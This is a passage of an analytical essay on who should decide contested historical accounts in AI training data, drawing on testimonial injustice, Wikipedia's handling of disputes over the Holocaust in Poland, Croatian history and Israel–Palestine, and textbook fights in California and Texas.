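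Neutrality might instead be a quality of the finished answer. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, 2026) defines a neutral answer as one that wins as much approval as possible from opposed groups while keeping their approval balanced. In a study with 7,434 participants and 208,152 ratings, the default answers of GPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama leaned liberal, while Grok's did not. Because these models had all been through post-training, we can't tell from this result which way untouched web text would lean, but it is evidence that developers have to measure neutrality rather than assume it. Approval is a poor guide for events that some people deny, though, because an answer could win over deniers by leaving out the deaths.

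### The argument from special standing

Victims and their descendants have a different claim to authority. Those who lived through an event know things about it that outsiders don't, but outsiders have often disbelieved them out of prejudice. A fair procedure should correct that injustice, so, on this argument, victims and their descendants should decide what a model learns about the event.

The philosopher Miranda Fricker (2007), in *Testimonial Injustice*, argues that a speaker suffers testimonial injustice when a hearer's prejudice leads the hearer to give the speaker too little credibility. In her main example, from Harper Lee's novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*, an all-white jury in 1930s Alabama convicts Tom Robinson, a black man, of raping a white girl, although her attacker led with his left fist and Robinson's left arm is disabled. The jurors sincerely disbelieve Robinson because of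 his race. Fricker calls such an injustice systematic when the same prejudice also harms the person in other areas, such as work, politics and the law.

Another of Fricker's examples, closer to dataset review, involves referees at a science journal who have a dogmatic prejudice against a research method and so give too little credit to anyone who uses it. A developer's reviewers could do the same to oral history by treating archives as the only real evidence. If most of the oral accounts came from a people whose colonisers had kept the archives, the reviewers' prejudice could add to an older injustice.

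This supports the premise about prejudice but not the conclusion. Fricker holds that a hearer must give a speaker credibility in proportion to the evidence that the speaker is telling the truth. The jury should have believed Robinson because the evidence supported him. Fricker also distinguishes prejudice from innocent error, so a reviewer who doubts a witness after a careful and honest check does the witness no testimonial injustice, even if the doubt is mistaken.

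The premise about special knowledge also has limits. Treblinka's survivors knew far better than any historian could what guards had done there, but it was harder to know whether a man in a courtroom more than forty years later was one of those guards. The Forward's *Nazi-Hunters Made Demjanjuk Infamous* reports that the survivors who had identified Demjanjuk still believed he was Ivan after the Supreme Court's ruling. The judges could respect their undoubted sincerity and still give weight to documents that pointed to another man.

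Descendants usually have less direct knowledge, though they may hold letters, photographs and stories that no archive has. They also have a stake in the decision, because denying a massacre can insult or endanger the group it targeted. That stake is a strong reason to consult them, but it isn't evidence of what happened.

Giving victims the decision would also require someone to choose who speaks for them. In 2020 Lee Yong-soo, a survivor of the Japanese military's brothels, publicly accused South Korea's best-known support group of exploiting the survivors. Some disputes have victims on more than one side. Palestinians whose grandparents lost their homes in 1948 and Israelis whose grandparents fled Arab countries could both claim special standing, and deferring to victims gives no way to choose between their accounts.

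The argument does establish a right to be heard. Hutton Ferris and Kniess (2026), in *Should We Use Citizens' Assemblies to Make Health Policy?*, note that including people with direct experience can correct testimonial injustices and bring out reasons that experts miss. A developer would therefore tell affected groups about a proposed dataset in a language they read, accept testimony as well as documents, and answer their main points in writing. Nyrup's view of the activists' reasons also applies to the reasons these groups give, which a decision should respond to but need not treat as decisive.

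Affected people have a right to decide some things, such as how their own private records are used. A family that owns an unpublished wartime diary can refuse to let a developer train on it. If they publish the diary, historians may draw conclusions from it that the family rejects.

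## Neutrality through rules on sources and conduct: Wikipedia's record

Wikipedia's volunteers have argued over disputed history since 2001. They do so in public, give their reasons, and can appeal many of the decisions that bind them, so they meet several of the five criteria better than any AI developer does. Their decisions also reach chatbots, because many developers train on Wikipedia's articles and search tools often return them.

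### The rules on content

Wikipedia's neutral point of view rule requires articles to cover the significant views found in reliable sources, fairly and in proportion. Editors attribute disputed opinions to the people who hold them and state undisputed facts plainly. Under the due weight rule, a view gets space according to its support in reliable sources, regardless of how many editors or members of the public hold it. An article on radio would therefore explain the cases for both Popov and Marconi, while an article on the Korean alphabet would have no reason to credit King Sejo.

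Wikipedia editors consider a source reliable if it has a reputation for checking facts, and for history they prefer academic books and journals. They keep a public list that grades frequently discussed publications from "generally reliable" down to "deprecated". Editors should almost never cite deprecated publications. Nobody may add their own discoveries, so a historian who found an unknown letter by Popov would have to publish it elsewhere before an article could mention it.

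Under these rules, editors don't have to judge historical evidence, but they still have to judge who is qualified to do so. Articles also reproduce the faults of the literature they draw on. If most published work on a massacre repeats a government's account, editors who follow the rules will give that account most of the space in the article.

### Who decides a dispute

Suppose one editor rewrites the opening of the article on radio to credit Popov alone, and another restores the old text. According to Wikipedia's dispute resolution page, they should first try to reach a consensus on the article's talk page, along with anyone else who is interested. If only two people are involved, they can ask an outsider for a third opinion. They can also post on a noticeboard, where uninvolved editors might discuss whether a Soviet biography of Popov is reliable.

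If that fails, either editor can put a specific question to the whole community by opening a request for comment. The request normally runs for 30 days, according to Wikipedia's dispute resolution noticeboard FAQ. An experienced editor who took no part in the discussion can then close it by stating what the participants agreed. The closer is supposed to judge the arguments by Wikipedia's policies instead of counting votes, and needs no training in history.

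Wikipedia applies stricter rules to "contentious topics", which its Arbitration Committee designates. On these topics, administrators, who are volunteers who can block accounts and lock pages, can limit how often an editor undoes other people's changes or ban the editor from the topic. On the Arab–Israeli conflict, only accounts that are at least 30 days old and have made at least 500 edits may change articles.

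Other editors elect the committee's members, who are volunteers. Wikipedia's arbitration requests page gives the committee the final decision "primarily for serious conduct disputes", and the dispute resolution page excludes requests about article content. Even the highest panel in the system therefore cannot decide a historical question such as who invented radio. This limit is sensible, because a small elected panel with the power to rule on history would be an obvious target for capture. The limit also has a drawback, as a dispute over Poland showed.

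### The Holocaust in Poland

In *Wikipedia's Intentional Distortion of the History of the Holocaust* (2023), the historians Grabowski and Klein accused a group of editors of promoting a Polish nationalist account on English Wikipedia. They examined 25 articles and nearly 300 associated pages, including talk pages, noticeboards and arbitration cases. They also interviewed editors and used Wikipedia's tools to measure each editor's contributions.

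According to Grabowski and Klein, the articles equated Polish suffering with Jewish suffering, played down Polish antisemitism, and exaggerated how much Poles had done to save Jews. The articles also overstated Jewish collaboration with the Nazis and suggested that Jews had betrayed Poland to the Communists or brought persecution on themselves. None of these claims denied that Germany had murdered Poland's Jews.

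The most notorious example was an article about a concentration camp in Warsaw. For fifteen years it contained a false story that the Germans had killed 200,000 people there, mostly non-Jewish Poles, in a giant gas chamber. Two editors removed the story in 2019.

Most of the other faults were harder to spot. An article on rescuers stated that the Germans had executed thousands of Poles solely for saving Jews. Research from the 1980s and 1990s put the number closer to 800, and historians have since lowered it. The same article said that less than 0.1 per cent of Poles had collaborated. Grabowski and Klein traced this figure to its apparent origin, a 1960s essay that gave no source, and they point out that any such figure depends on how one defines collaboration. The article also credited the courier Jan Karski with carrying abroad a report by Witold Pilecki, a Polish officer, but Pilecki wrote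 it in the summer of 1943 and Karski had left Poland in autumn 1942.

Grabowski and Klein named eleven current or former editors who had together written 67 per cent of the article on the history of the Jews in Poland and 70 per cent of the one on Naliboki, the site of a wartime massacre. These shares are weaker evidence than they look, because the tool counts characters without separating prose from citations or accurate text from false. The study's footnotes also trace the sentence about thousands of executions to an anonymous user in 2009, and an earlier version to an editor who was not among the eleven. The case against the group therefore depends less on who first wrote the errors than on who defended them and their sources.

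#### The editors' replies

Piotr Konieczny, a university researcher who edits as Piotrus, replied within a week in Gazeta Wyborcza, the Polish newspaper that had carried a summary of the study. According to The Signpost (2023), a newspaper that Wikipedia's volunteers produce, his main objections were that many of the study's claims did not match the edit histories and that it quoted selectively. Another of the accused, known as Volunteer Marek, published a multi-part reply on Substack.

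Outsiders could check such objections because Wikipedia keeps the earlier versions of its pages. Nathan TeBlunthuis reviewed the study in a research newsletter, *"Wikipedia's Intentional Distortion of the Holocaust" in Poland* (TeBlunthuis, Konieczny and Bayer, 2023). Konieczny reviewed a different paper in the same newsletter. TeBlunthuis found that only some of the alleged errors were real. One real error was that Grabowski and Klein had undercounted academic citations of Richard Lukas, whom they consider unreliable and whom Wikipedia cites far more than leading Holocaust historians. Klein's corrected figures still supported their conclusion. TeBlunthuis accepted that the study had overlooked much good work by the accused editors, including some removal of distortions, but considered its errors minor compared with its evidence.

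Readers of the review then argued about Lukas's standing as an author. One pointed out that the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum includes his book *The Forgotten Holocaust* in a bibliography on its website. Another answered that a bibliography of a library's holdings is not a recommendation. The reliable sources rule encourages this kind of argument, and neither reader had to discuss whether Lukas's figures were right.

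#### A ruling on conduct

The Arbitration Committee accepted the case on 13 March 2023 in response to the study. The case covered the conduct of named parties, according to The Signpost's report on the "World War II and the history of Jews in Poland" case (2023). *Final decision in "World War II and the history of Jews in Poland"* (Bri, 2023) reports that when the committee published its decision on 20 May, it said it was not ruling on the disputed historical facts or the study's accuracy.

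According to TeBlunthuis, this division between content and conduct had already worked against accuracy. Administrators had repeatedly dismissed complaints about false content because they concerned content, not conduct. Three complaints led to arbitration cases, but strict word limits left little room to explain to non-experts why a source was misleading. Editors skilled in procedure could turn a dispute about history into one about somebody's behaviour.

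According to its noticeboard, Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee banned three editors from the topic and let them appeal after twelve months. They were Volunteer Marek; an editor called My very best wishes, who had disruptively defended Volunteer Marek and Konieczny; and François Robere. JTA's *Wikipedia disciplines editors in Holocaust distortion dispute but sidesteps debate* reports that Robere had tried to correct the distortions and that the committee barred him for incivility. A majority of the twelve arbitrators rejected a proposal to ban Volunteer Marek from Wikipedia altogether. Konieczny received only a reminder to be careful about contacting other editors outside the site. During the case, the committee also blocked one of the eleven accounts that Grabowski and Klein had named. It had concluded that the account's owner also owned another of the eleven, which Wikipedia had blocked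 in 2011.

The committee also changed the rule on sources for Polish history between 1933 and 1945 and for the history of Jews in Poland. If someone removes a source, nobody may restore it without first winning consensus on the article's talk page or at the Reliable Sources Noticeboard, unless it is a peer-reviewed article, an academic book from a reputable publisher or an article from a reputable institution. Administrators can enforce the rule with bans and blocks. The rule helps keep weak sources out, and it doesn't require any arbitrator to know Polish history.

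But some of the sources that Grabowski and Klein criticised might meet Wikipedia's sourcing rules. The article on rescuers cited Lukas's *Out of the Inferno*, published by the University Press of Kentucky, for its claim about executions. Editors could also argue at length over whether Poland's state history institute is a reputable institution. It had more than 400 employees with doctorates in 2020, but Grabowski and Klein describe its purpose as clearing Poland's name.

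Klein criticised the committee's proposed decision in Chapman University's *Ruling on Wikipedia's Distortion of Holocaust History Lacks Depth*. Klein argued that the arbitrators had not addressed the false content the study identified, and that their message was "there's no problem with falsifying the past; just be nice about it". Klein thought they lacked the expertise to recognise a lie about the subject and should have asked historians for help.

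Klein's complaint that the committee had done nothing about fringe sources is too strong, since the final decision included the rule on restoring them. The rest of the criticism is sound. The rule does not stop an editor from citing a good book for something the book doesn't contain, and the committee corrected no articles. Other editors could still correct them, but they had just seen the committee ban someone who tried. Historians could have provided the expertise the committee lacked, but it would have had to choose which ones to ask, in a country whose government pays many of them.

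### The capture of Croatian Wikipedia

English Wikipedia has so many editors that a determined group usually meets opposition. But a small group of administrators controlled Croatian Wikipedia from at least 2011 to 2020 and used it to promote far-right accounts of the past. In 2021 the Wikimedia Foundation, the American charity that hosts Wikipedia, published an outside expert's assessment. The expert found that articles played down the crimes of the Ustaše, the fascist movement that ruled Croatia during the Second World War. One article described Jasenovac, where the Ustaše murdered perhaps 80,000 to 100,000 people, as a collection and labour camp.

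The administrators blocked editors who objected. Croatian newspapers exposed the problem in 2013, and the education minister advised pupils not to use the site. But each language edition governs itself, and the group stayed in charge for seven more years. It lost control after editors from across Wikimedia's projects banned one of its leading members in late 2020.

Neutral point of view was official policy on Croatian Wikipedia the whole time. In *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community*, Kharazian, Starbird and Hill (2024) asked why Serbian Wikipedia, an edition of similar age and size, had largely escaped the Croatian edition's fate. They interviewed members of both communities and proposed that three conditions together had made the Croatian edition vulnerable. It was an attractive target, its early administration was not very open to new people, and its members preferred informal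 personal authority to formal institutions. A comparison of two editions cannot prove that these were the causes. But both editions had the same written rules, so the rules are unlikely to explain Serbian Wikipedia's better record.

The damage may outlast the group, because a model trained on a 2015 copy of Croatian Wikipedia learned from the distorted articles. Waight and colleagues' findings suggest that such text has more influence in a language with little other text online.

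### Israel and Palestine

Wikipedia applies some of its strictest rules to articles on Israel and Palestine, which attract many editors on each side, but the disputes have continued. The committee decided a case on these articles in January 2025. During the evidence phase, one participant analysed 12 long discussions from the Zionism talk page as a small-scale picture of the whole problem (Bri, 2024, *Palestine-Israel articles 5*).

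Barkeep49 (2025), an editor who had served on the committee, examined all requests to enforce its rulings that administrators closed between 1 January and 16 December 2024. Those about Israel and Palestine did not look statistically different from requests on other topics. This is some evidence against the idea that administrators find the subject uniquely difficult, but the data cover only complaints about behaviour, so a biased article that nobody fought over would not appear in them.

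The committee closed the case on 23 January 2025. It banned eight editors from the topic, including two pro-Israel editors, and gave one pro-Israel editor a suspended ban from the whole site, according to Jewish Journal's *Wikipedia's Supreme Court Topic Bans 8 Editors from Israel-Palestine Area* (2025). It also created a penalty for people who concentrate on the conflict. An editor under this restriction may make no more than a third of their edits in any 30 days to pages about the conflict, according to Bri's *Palestine-Israel articles 5 has closed* (2025). The restriction is easy to check and requires no judgement about history, but it would be as hard to comply with for a historian who edits only articles about 1948 as for a propagandist.

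Coordination outside the site is harder to detect. The Jerusalem Post reported that the committee banned two editors indefinitely and restricted three others over canvassing, or recruiting people to a discussion to sway the result. On 25 April 2025 the committee announced that it had banned two editors from the whole site for misconduct outside it. It had reviewed a 244-page dossier on a chat channel about Wikipedia run by the activist group Tech for Palestine. Jewish Journal's *Wikipedia's Supreme Court Bans Two Editors for Offsite Misconduct* (2025) quotes editors who found the decision slow and "toothless".

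#### What banned editors leave behind

In June 2024 editors rated the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American Jewish organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, as an unreliable source on Israel and Zionism. In response to the 2025 case, the ADL said that several of the banned editors had taken part in the discussions that led to this rating, according to The Times of Israel's *Edit wars over Israel spur rare ban of 8 Wikipedia editors*. The bans did not by themselves reopen the decision.

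In October 2026 the ADL made a wider complaint of this kind, arguing in *Damage Done* (2026) that nobody had reviewed the banned editors' work and that bias still shaped the articles. According to Israel National News' *ADL* (2026), the ADL accused 19 active accounts of influencing coverage of Israel, Hamas and the attack of 7 October 2023. The Israeli journalist אדלסון (2026) writes in *טבח ה-7 באוקטובר, חמאס ומשפחת ביבס* that the changes the ADL criticised included the removal of testimony about sexual violence.

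A month later, an opposing report, Tech for Palestine's *Israel Is Attacking Wikipedia* (2026), alleged twenty years of attacks on the encyclopedia and accused the ADL of a pressure campaign against the Wikimedia Foundation. It presented the dispute as a struggle over what AI systems learn. Both organisations are parties to the conflict. The ADL wants to regain its standing as a source, and Tech for Palestine ran the channel that the committee investigated. Their reports are useful as lists of edits to check, but a developer should not treat either as a ruling on Wikipedia's accuracy.

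#### The "Gaza genocide" article

The most prominent recent argument concerned one sentence in the article "Gaza genocide". Semafor's *Wikipedia founder says 'Gaza genocide' page lacked neutrality* (2025) reports that the sentence described Israel's "ongoing, intentional, and systematic destruction of the Palestinian people" without attributing the description to anyone. Gizmodo's *Wikipedia Article on Gaza Genocide Locked Over Alleged Bias* reports that administrators had already locked the page when Wikipedia co-founder Jimmy Wales objected on 2 November 2025. He considered the claim highly contested and the article a "particularly egregious" failure of neutrality. Ynetnews' *Wikipedia co-founder Jimmy Wales intervenes over 'Gaza genocide' page, citing anti-Israel bias* adds that he reminded editors that consensus could not override the neutrality policy.

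In a December letter, the Council on American-Islamic Relations, a Muslim civil rights group, urged Wikimedia's leaders not to force changes (CAIR, 2025). It called Wales unfit to comment because he had described himself as a strong supporter of Israel and had received a $1 million award from Tel Aviv University. That is a fair point about his independence, but it doesn't settle whether the sentence broke the rule.

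Both sides could cite the neutrality policy. Wales could point to the requirement to attribute seriously contested claims, and defenders of the wording could answer that due weight depends on reliable sources, not on how many governments object. By then a United Nations commission of inquiry and the International Association of Genocide Scholars had concluded that Israel was committing genocide. The claim was still contested, because Israel rejected it, some scholars disputed it, and the International Court of Justice had not ruled. The word "genocide" also involves a legal judgement about intent. An opening that named the bodies and scholars who had reached the conclusion, then reported Israel's denial, would have met Wales's objection without giving the two positions equal space.

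Wales only argued his case on a talk page, because a founder has no special right to rewrite an article. No such limit stops an AI developer's chief executive who dislikes a model's answer from having it changed.

### How often the procedure works

Well-known cases are a poor guide to how the system normally performs. In *Deliberation and Resolution on Wikipedia* (2018), Im, Zhang and colleagues collected 7,316 requests for comment from seven years of English Wikipedia and found that about a third had lapsed without a resolution. Quarrelling, badly framed questions and a lack of interested or experienced participants contributed. The sample covered every kind of subject, so the rate for disputed history could differ. When a request lapses, the existing text usually stays, which favours whoever wrote it.

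Participation is uneven too. A study of 354 articles on the independence of former French colonies in Africa, summarised by TeBlunthuis and colleagues, found that users in France had made most of the edits. Editors in the African successor states were at a disadvantage mainly because there were fewer of them, since an individual editor in France was only slightly more successful at keeping a contribution visible. TeBlunthuis also cites more encouraging research, which found that editors with opposing politics made Wikipedia more resistant to partisan misinformation by holding one another to the same policies.

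#### How neutrality came to exclude fringe views

The political scientist Sverrir Steinsson offers the most detailed explanation of how English Wikipedia became more reliable. In *Rule Ambiguity, Institutional Clashes, and Population Loss* (2023), Steinsson followed 63 articles on subjects such as alternative medicine and conspiracy theories. Early versions of many articles treated fringe claims as respectable or as one side of an open debate. Later versions increasingly identified the claims as fringe or set out to debunk them.

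Steinsson argues that the main cause was a change in how editors interpreted the ambiguous neutrality rule. Some took neutrality to mean equal treatment for all sides, and others took it to mean following the best sources. The second group won several early disputes. Some of their opponents gave up and left, and administrators sanctioned others, so the next dispute began with fewer defenders of fringe views. Over time, the second group's interpretation became the normal one.

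Larry Sanger, Wikipedia's other co-founder and now a critic of it, regards this as a departure from neutrality. In his January 2002 draft of the policy, he told editors not to "state, imply, or insinuate that any one side is correct". Taken literally, that wording would stop an article from stating that the Holocaust happened, because some people deny it. The current rule is better for that reason, but it gives a lot of power to whoever decides which views are fringe.

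The process Steinsson describes can also make an encyclopedia worse. Croatian Wikipedia lost editors too, because its administrators blocked dissenters until few remained to challenge them. On English Wikipedia, the winning side followed scientific and scholarly consensus, which was relatively easy to identify for homeopathy but is harder to identify in a dispute between national histories. Most of the articles Steinsson studied were not about such disputes.

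### What a developer could copy

A developer could adopt graded sources with few changes. It could publish a ranked list of the kinds of sources it accepts for historical datasets, with peer-reviewed work at the top, and require a proposer to defend any weaker source that a reviewer removes. It would also need to check that each cited work supports the claim attached to it, since the Polish case showed how much distortion respectable citations can conceal.

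Publishing the reasons for accepting or refusing a dataset would also be easy. Konieczny could test Grabowski and Klein's accusations, and TeBlunthuis could test Konieczny's objections, because Wikipedia's edits and the arguments over them were public. Published reasons would give outsiders a similar chance to find mistakes.

A developer could also penalize manipulation as Wikipedia does, by refusing further material from a proposer that hides a sponsor, invents a source or uses several names to simulate independent support. It should also review everything it has already accepted from that proposer. The ADL accuses Wikipedia of failing to review banned editors' earlier work in this way.

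A reader who doubts a sentence about Jasenovac on Wikipedia can check the edit history to see when it was added and by which account. A model's weights have no equivalent. The nearest substitute for tracing a chatbot's answer is a phrase-matching tool such as OLMoTrace, which can't identify the passage responsible.

Wikipedia also depends on many people whom no single employer can dismiss. An AI developer's own staff write the rules, apply them and hear the complaints, which is closer to how Croatian Wikipedia worked under its administrators than to how the English edition works. Outside reviewers would help only if the company could not remove them for disagreeing.

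The greatest difference between Wikipedia and a trained model is the speed of correction. Any editor can undo a bad change to an unlocked article within a minute. When editors removed the claim about a Warsaw gas chamber in 2019, it disappeared from the article at once, but a model trained on an older copy would have kept it at least until its developer trained the model again.

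## Political authority over textbooks and curricula

School authorities have to rule on what happened in the past, which Wikipedia's arbitrators refuse to do. They decide which accounts millions of children will study, and outside groups send them corrections, much as a ministry or a campaign might send a dataset to an AI developer. Some of these disputes have ended up in court, where judges had to decide which parts of the authorities' decisions they could review.

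### The argument from a democratic mandate

Supporters of giving the decision to public bodies argue that the teaching of history is a public matter, because citizens pay for schools and live with the results. They add that evidence alone can't settle a curriculum. Historians can establish when King Sejong promulgated the Korean alphabet, but not whether ten-year-olds should spend a week on it. In a democracy, supporters argue, shared questions of value belong to people whom citizens can elect and remove, so an elected board, or one appointed by elected officials, should decide what schools teach. A Republican member of the Texas board made the same point in 2010, saying "The buck stops at the board" in a debate reported in The Texas Tribune's *History Standards in the Books* (2010).

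*Curriculum and Ideology* (Cantoni, Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2017) examined the effect of a new high school curriculum that Chinese provinces introduced in different years between 2004 and 2010. It surveyed about 2,000 undergraduates at Peking University and compared students who had just missed the new textbooks in their province with slightly younger ones who had studied them. Because provinces switched in different years, the study could separate the effect of the textbooks from general changes between year groups.

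The new books gave students more trust in the government, changed their views of democracy in the direction officials wanted, and made them more sceptical of free markets. The shifts were about a fifth of a standard deviation, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 58th. Views on the environment and ethnic minorities hardly changed, and the evidence on behaviour was mixed. Peking University's students are also an unusual group. Still, the study supports the premise that a curriculum affects everyone. It doesn't show that voters should control the curriculum, because the government that changed these students' views was not elected.

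The premise about values supports letting a board decide how many lessons the American Civil War gets, but not what caused the war.

### California's textbook review of 2005–06

In California the governor appoints the State Board of Education, which approves textbooks after experts, teachers and the public comment. In January 2005 the board invited publishers to submit books for a sixth-grade course on ancient civilisations, and eleven did. The federal judge Frank Damrell (2009) described what happened next in *California Parents for the Equalization of Educational Materials v. Noonan*, separating what both sides accepted from what they disputed.

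Twelve subject experts and 62 other reviewers, mostly teachers, read the books first. At public hearings that September, Jewish, Muslim and Hindu organisations submitted long lists of edits. Jewish, Christian and Muslim groups had done this for years, but Hindu groups were taking part for the first time. The Hindu list came mainly from the Vedic Foundation and the Hindu Education Foundation. Some Hindu pupils felt humiliated by textbooks that dwelt on untouchability and widows burning themselves, and the foundations wanted Hinduism to get the same consideration as other religions.

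Many of their edits corrected plain errors. One book illustrated its text on Hinduism with a photograph of a mosque, and another apparently captioned a picture of a Muslim at prayer "A Brahman". Other edits concerned a real scholarly dispute. California's standards called for publishers to discuss "the significance of the Aryan invasion" of India, although many scholars had come to favor the idea of a gradual migration. The foundations wanted pupils to learn that the origins of the Indo-Aryans were controversial.

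The most disputed edits concerned how the textbooks described ancient Indian society. One book stated that men had many more rights than women, and the foundations wanted it to say that men had different duties as well as different rights. They also wanted to replace another book's mention of a hymn describing the four castes with the "interrelationship and interdependence" of four social classes.

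#### Choosing the experts

The state's education department hired Shiva Bajpai, a retired historian recommended by the Hindu Education Foundation, to review the Hindu edits. Bajpai approved nearly all of them, and a committee passed them on to the board.

On 7 November Michael Witzel, professor of Sanskrit at Harvard, wrote to the board that the proposed changes to early Indian history were politically motivated. A second letter followed the next day, signed by nearly 50 scholars, including Romila Thapar, a leading historian of ancient India. The scholars linked the edits to Hindutva, or Hindu nationalism, and warned that India had only recently removed similar changes from its own textbooks.

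California Parents for the Equalization of Educational Materials (CAPEEM), a group founded to sue over the review, later objected that these letters contained no scholarly argument and mentioned no specific edit. The passage Damrell quotes is indeed about who wanted the changes and why, but a correction proposed by a nationalist, such as one about a photograph of a mosque, can still be right.

The board told its advisory Curriculum Commission to accept only edits that improved factual accuracy. The department then hired Witzel, the leading objector to the edits, and two other academics, Stanley Wolpert and James Heitzman, to review the list again. According to CAPEEM, officials had checked Bajpai's links to publishers but not Wolpert's, although a publisher with a book under review was paying Wolpert as a consultant. When asked to correct the dates of two Hindu epics, the three scholars replied,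 "Who in Sixth Grade cares which epic was 'written' first?" The dates were the kind of factual matter the board had asked about, and the remark gave the Hindu groups reason to doubt that the scholars had considered their other requests seriously.

On 2 December the commission recommended 153 edits, and by the department's count 97 of them contradicted the three scholars' advice. One commissioner said the commission had to err on the side of sensitivity towards religion. Another 130 scholars protested that a small, well-organised group claiming to speak for all Hindus had dominated the proceedings.

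Organisations of Dalits, whom the caste system treats as untouchable, also told the board that the edits softened the truth about caste violence. A civic group called Friends of South Asia and a federation of Tamil associations opposed the changes too. If the board had deferred to "the Hindu community", it would have had to decide which Hindus belonged to it.

#### How the board sorted the edits

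The board's president, Ruth Green, called a closed meeting on 6 January 2006, where Bajpai and Witzel went through the Hindu edits and agreed on many of them. Neither foundation had a representative there. Staff then drew up a new list and posted it online before a public hearing on 27 February. About 104 people spoke at the hearing in two hours, and others ran out of time. On 8 March the board approved the result by nine votes to none, with two abstentions.

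The revised book dropped the mosque and the mislabelled picture but kept the sentence about men having many more rights than women and most of the material on caste. It changed "conquered" to "came to" in describing the Aryans' arrival in northern India, though it still called them invaders, and added a sentence saying that the Indo-Aryans' origins were controversial. Ancient DNA has since strengthened the case for a migration from the Eurasian steppe in the second millennium BCE, so that sentence would need to be reviewed today.

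The board sorted the list reasonably. It corrected errors, marked one dispute as a dispute, and mostly refused to soften descriptions of well-documented inequality. The meeting that contributed most to this result was also the least open part of the process. Two specialists from opposite sides had to argue about particular sentences, which neither the petitions nor the hearings had required of anyone. A developer could arrange a similar meeting, publish a record of it, and let the people who proposed the corrections respond before training began.

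### What the courts decided

The Hindu American Foundation, an advocacy group, sued in state court, arguing that the books portrayed Hinduism inaccurately and that the board had adopted them under unlawful procedures. Manzo (2006) reported that in September 2006 the judge rejected the complaint about content but found that the state's rules for adopting textbooks had been invalid for more than a decade. California had to rewrite the rules, but the books stayed in classrooms. Both sides claimed victory (Pluralism Project, *In Textbook Dispute, Both Sides Claim Victory*).

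CAPEEM's federal case had a similarly mixed result. In February 2009, Judge Damrell held that its discrimination claim against the books' contents failed as a matter of law, and he dismissed its religion and free speech claims. But he found enough evidence for a trial on whether officials had treated the group's members fairly during the review. The parties settled later that year, so no court decided that question.

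Hindu groups returned in 2016, when California revised its curriculum framework, the guide that textbook publishers follow. A group of academics wanted some passages to say "South Asia" instead of "India", because the region's history covers several modern countries. Many Hindus thought this erased India. Dalit, Sikh and Muslim groups argued that the Hindu organisations were trying to hide caste and leave out minorities. The board kept "India" in most places and kept the discussion of caste, with language explaining that neither caste nor male dominance was unique to Hinduism or ancient India. The two sides lobbied again over the new textbooks in 2017.

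CAPEEM sued a second time, and the court dismissed three of its four claims, according to Hinduism Today. The fourth was that the standards and framework denigrated Hinduism. Courthouse News reports that Judge Charles Breyer rejected it because the plaintiffs had relied on hearsay and on lines taken out of context from the academics' emails. A federal appeals court agreed in 2020, holding that a few hostile passages were not enough for the claim to succeed unless the main effect was hostility to religion. It also credited the board with "careful crafting", according to Education Week (2020).

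Under that legal test, a curriculum can be lawful and still be mistaken about ancient India. American judges will examine how a board reached its decision and whether it attacked a religion, but they generally leave the history to the board, even when its account is inaccurate.

### The Texas State Board of Education

Texas voters elect the 15 members of the State Board of Education in partisan elections. The board sets social studies standards for a state with more than 5.5 million pupils, according to *Why Texas' Fight Over Social Studies Standards Has National Consequences* (Schwartz, 2026).

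#### The 2010 standards

A panel of teachers drafted the standards that the board debated in 2010. Board members then rewrote them, considering several hundred amendments in earlier rounds and more than 200 in the final week, according to Education Week (2010). Don McLeroy, who led the conservative faction and thought academics leaned too far to the left, said, "We are adding balance." The Society Pages quotes a New York Times report that nobody consulted a historian, sociologist or economist at the meetings. On 21 May the board adopted the standards in two party-line votes of 9 to 5, setting what some 4.8 million pupils would study for about a decade, eSchool News (2010) reported.

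The Thomas B. Fordham Institute, a conservative-leaning education think tank, gave Texas's standards 3 points out of 10 in *The State of State U.S. History Standards 2011* (2011) and called them a "politicized distortion of history". Liberty Institute (2011), a conservative legal group in Texas, replied that the review contained made-up facts, and pointed to nearly 18 months of public hearings. Long hearings suggest that the standards weren't rushed, but they don't show that the standards were accurate.

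Voters responded by choosing a more moderate candidate over McLeroy in the Republican primary on 2 March 2010, as The Christian Century reported, but he still had a seat when the board voted in May. The standards outlasted his term by years. In 2018 the board finally made what Jeremy Stern, one of Fordham's reviewers, described to Schwartz as a "good-faith effort" to return to the centre.

#### The 2025–26 rewrite

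In 2022 working groups of teachers, specialists and members of the public drafted standards for Texas with more on the state's diverse communities. The board postponed the revision after conservative groups and Republican legislators objected. When it resumed in September 2025, it voted 8 to 7 for a framework with more Texas and US history and less on world cultures. Two Republicans joined the Democrats in opposition. Two days earlier, in a preliminary vote that some members missed, a majority had backed a different plan that educators preferred, according to The Texas Tribune (2025).

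Almost none of the nine advisers who guided the rewrite had taught in Texas schools, and several were conservative activists or close to them, according to The Texas Tribune's *Texas poised to approve more Bible stories, history revamp* (2026). One adviser, the historian Donald Frazier, runs a centre at Schreiner University. The Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative group that campaigned for the rewrite, paid the centre $70,000 to develop state learning standards. The Texas Tribune reported in April 2026 that Democrats had demanded an investigation. The payment doesn't prove that Frazier's advice changed, but people on the losing side could reasonably expect a more independent adviser.

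Nearly 500 people spoke at the June 2026 meetings, which ran as late as 2 a.m. Tired board members mistakenly removed the American Revolution from the high school US history course and had to put it back. They also improved on some of their advisers' work by restoring a statement that the expansion of slavery was the central cause of the Civil War. Two of the advisers complained that their panel's recommendations did not reflect all its members' views. On 26 June the board adopted the standards for kindergarten to eighth grade by 9 votes to 5 (Cave, 2026, *SBOE approves controversial Social Studies TEKS, literary works list at June meeting*).

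The high school standards followed on 4 September. They require pupils to study early Islam through Muhammad's military campaigns, the regulation of slavery and "the taking of female captives as harem slaves". Edison (2026) reported in *Texas board OKs anti-Islamic rewrite of Texas social studies* that at least three of the board's own experts objected. The philosopher Robert Koons warned members against claims that did not come from "well-established secular sources". A motion to stop calling the campaigns "brutal" failed after a member called the word a "moral imperative", according to Defender Network. Muslim Texans had asked the board to restore a standard on Muslim contributions to algebra and astronomy that it deleted in April, but it did not.

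Supporters of the rewrite have a case. The Texas State Board of Education (2026) argues that studying history in chronological order gives pupils the context to think critically about it. Voters also elected the members who made these choices, and citizens can reasonably differ on how much time to give world history. The American Historical Association's *Support Honest History in Texas Public Schools* objects to how that time was allocated, but it also alleges dozens of errors and reliance on discredited interpretations. The board's electoral mandate is a much weaker answer to these last two complaints, because Koons was asking whether the sources were reliable, and a majority vote has no bearing on that.

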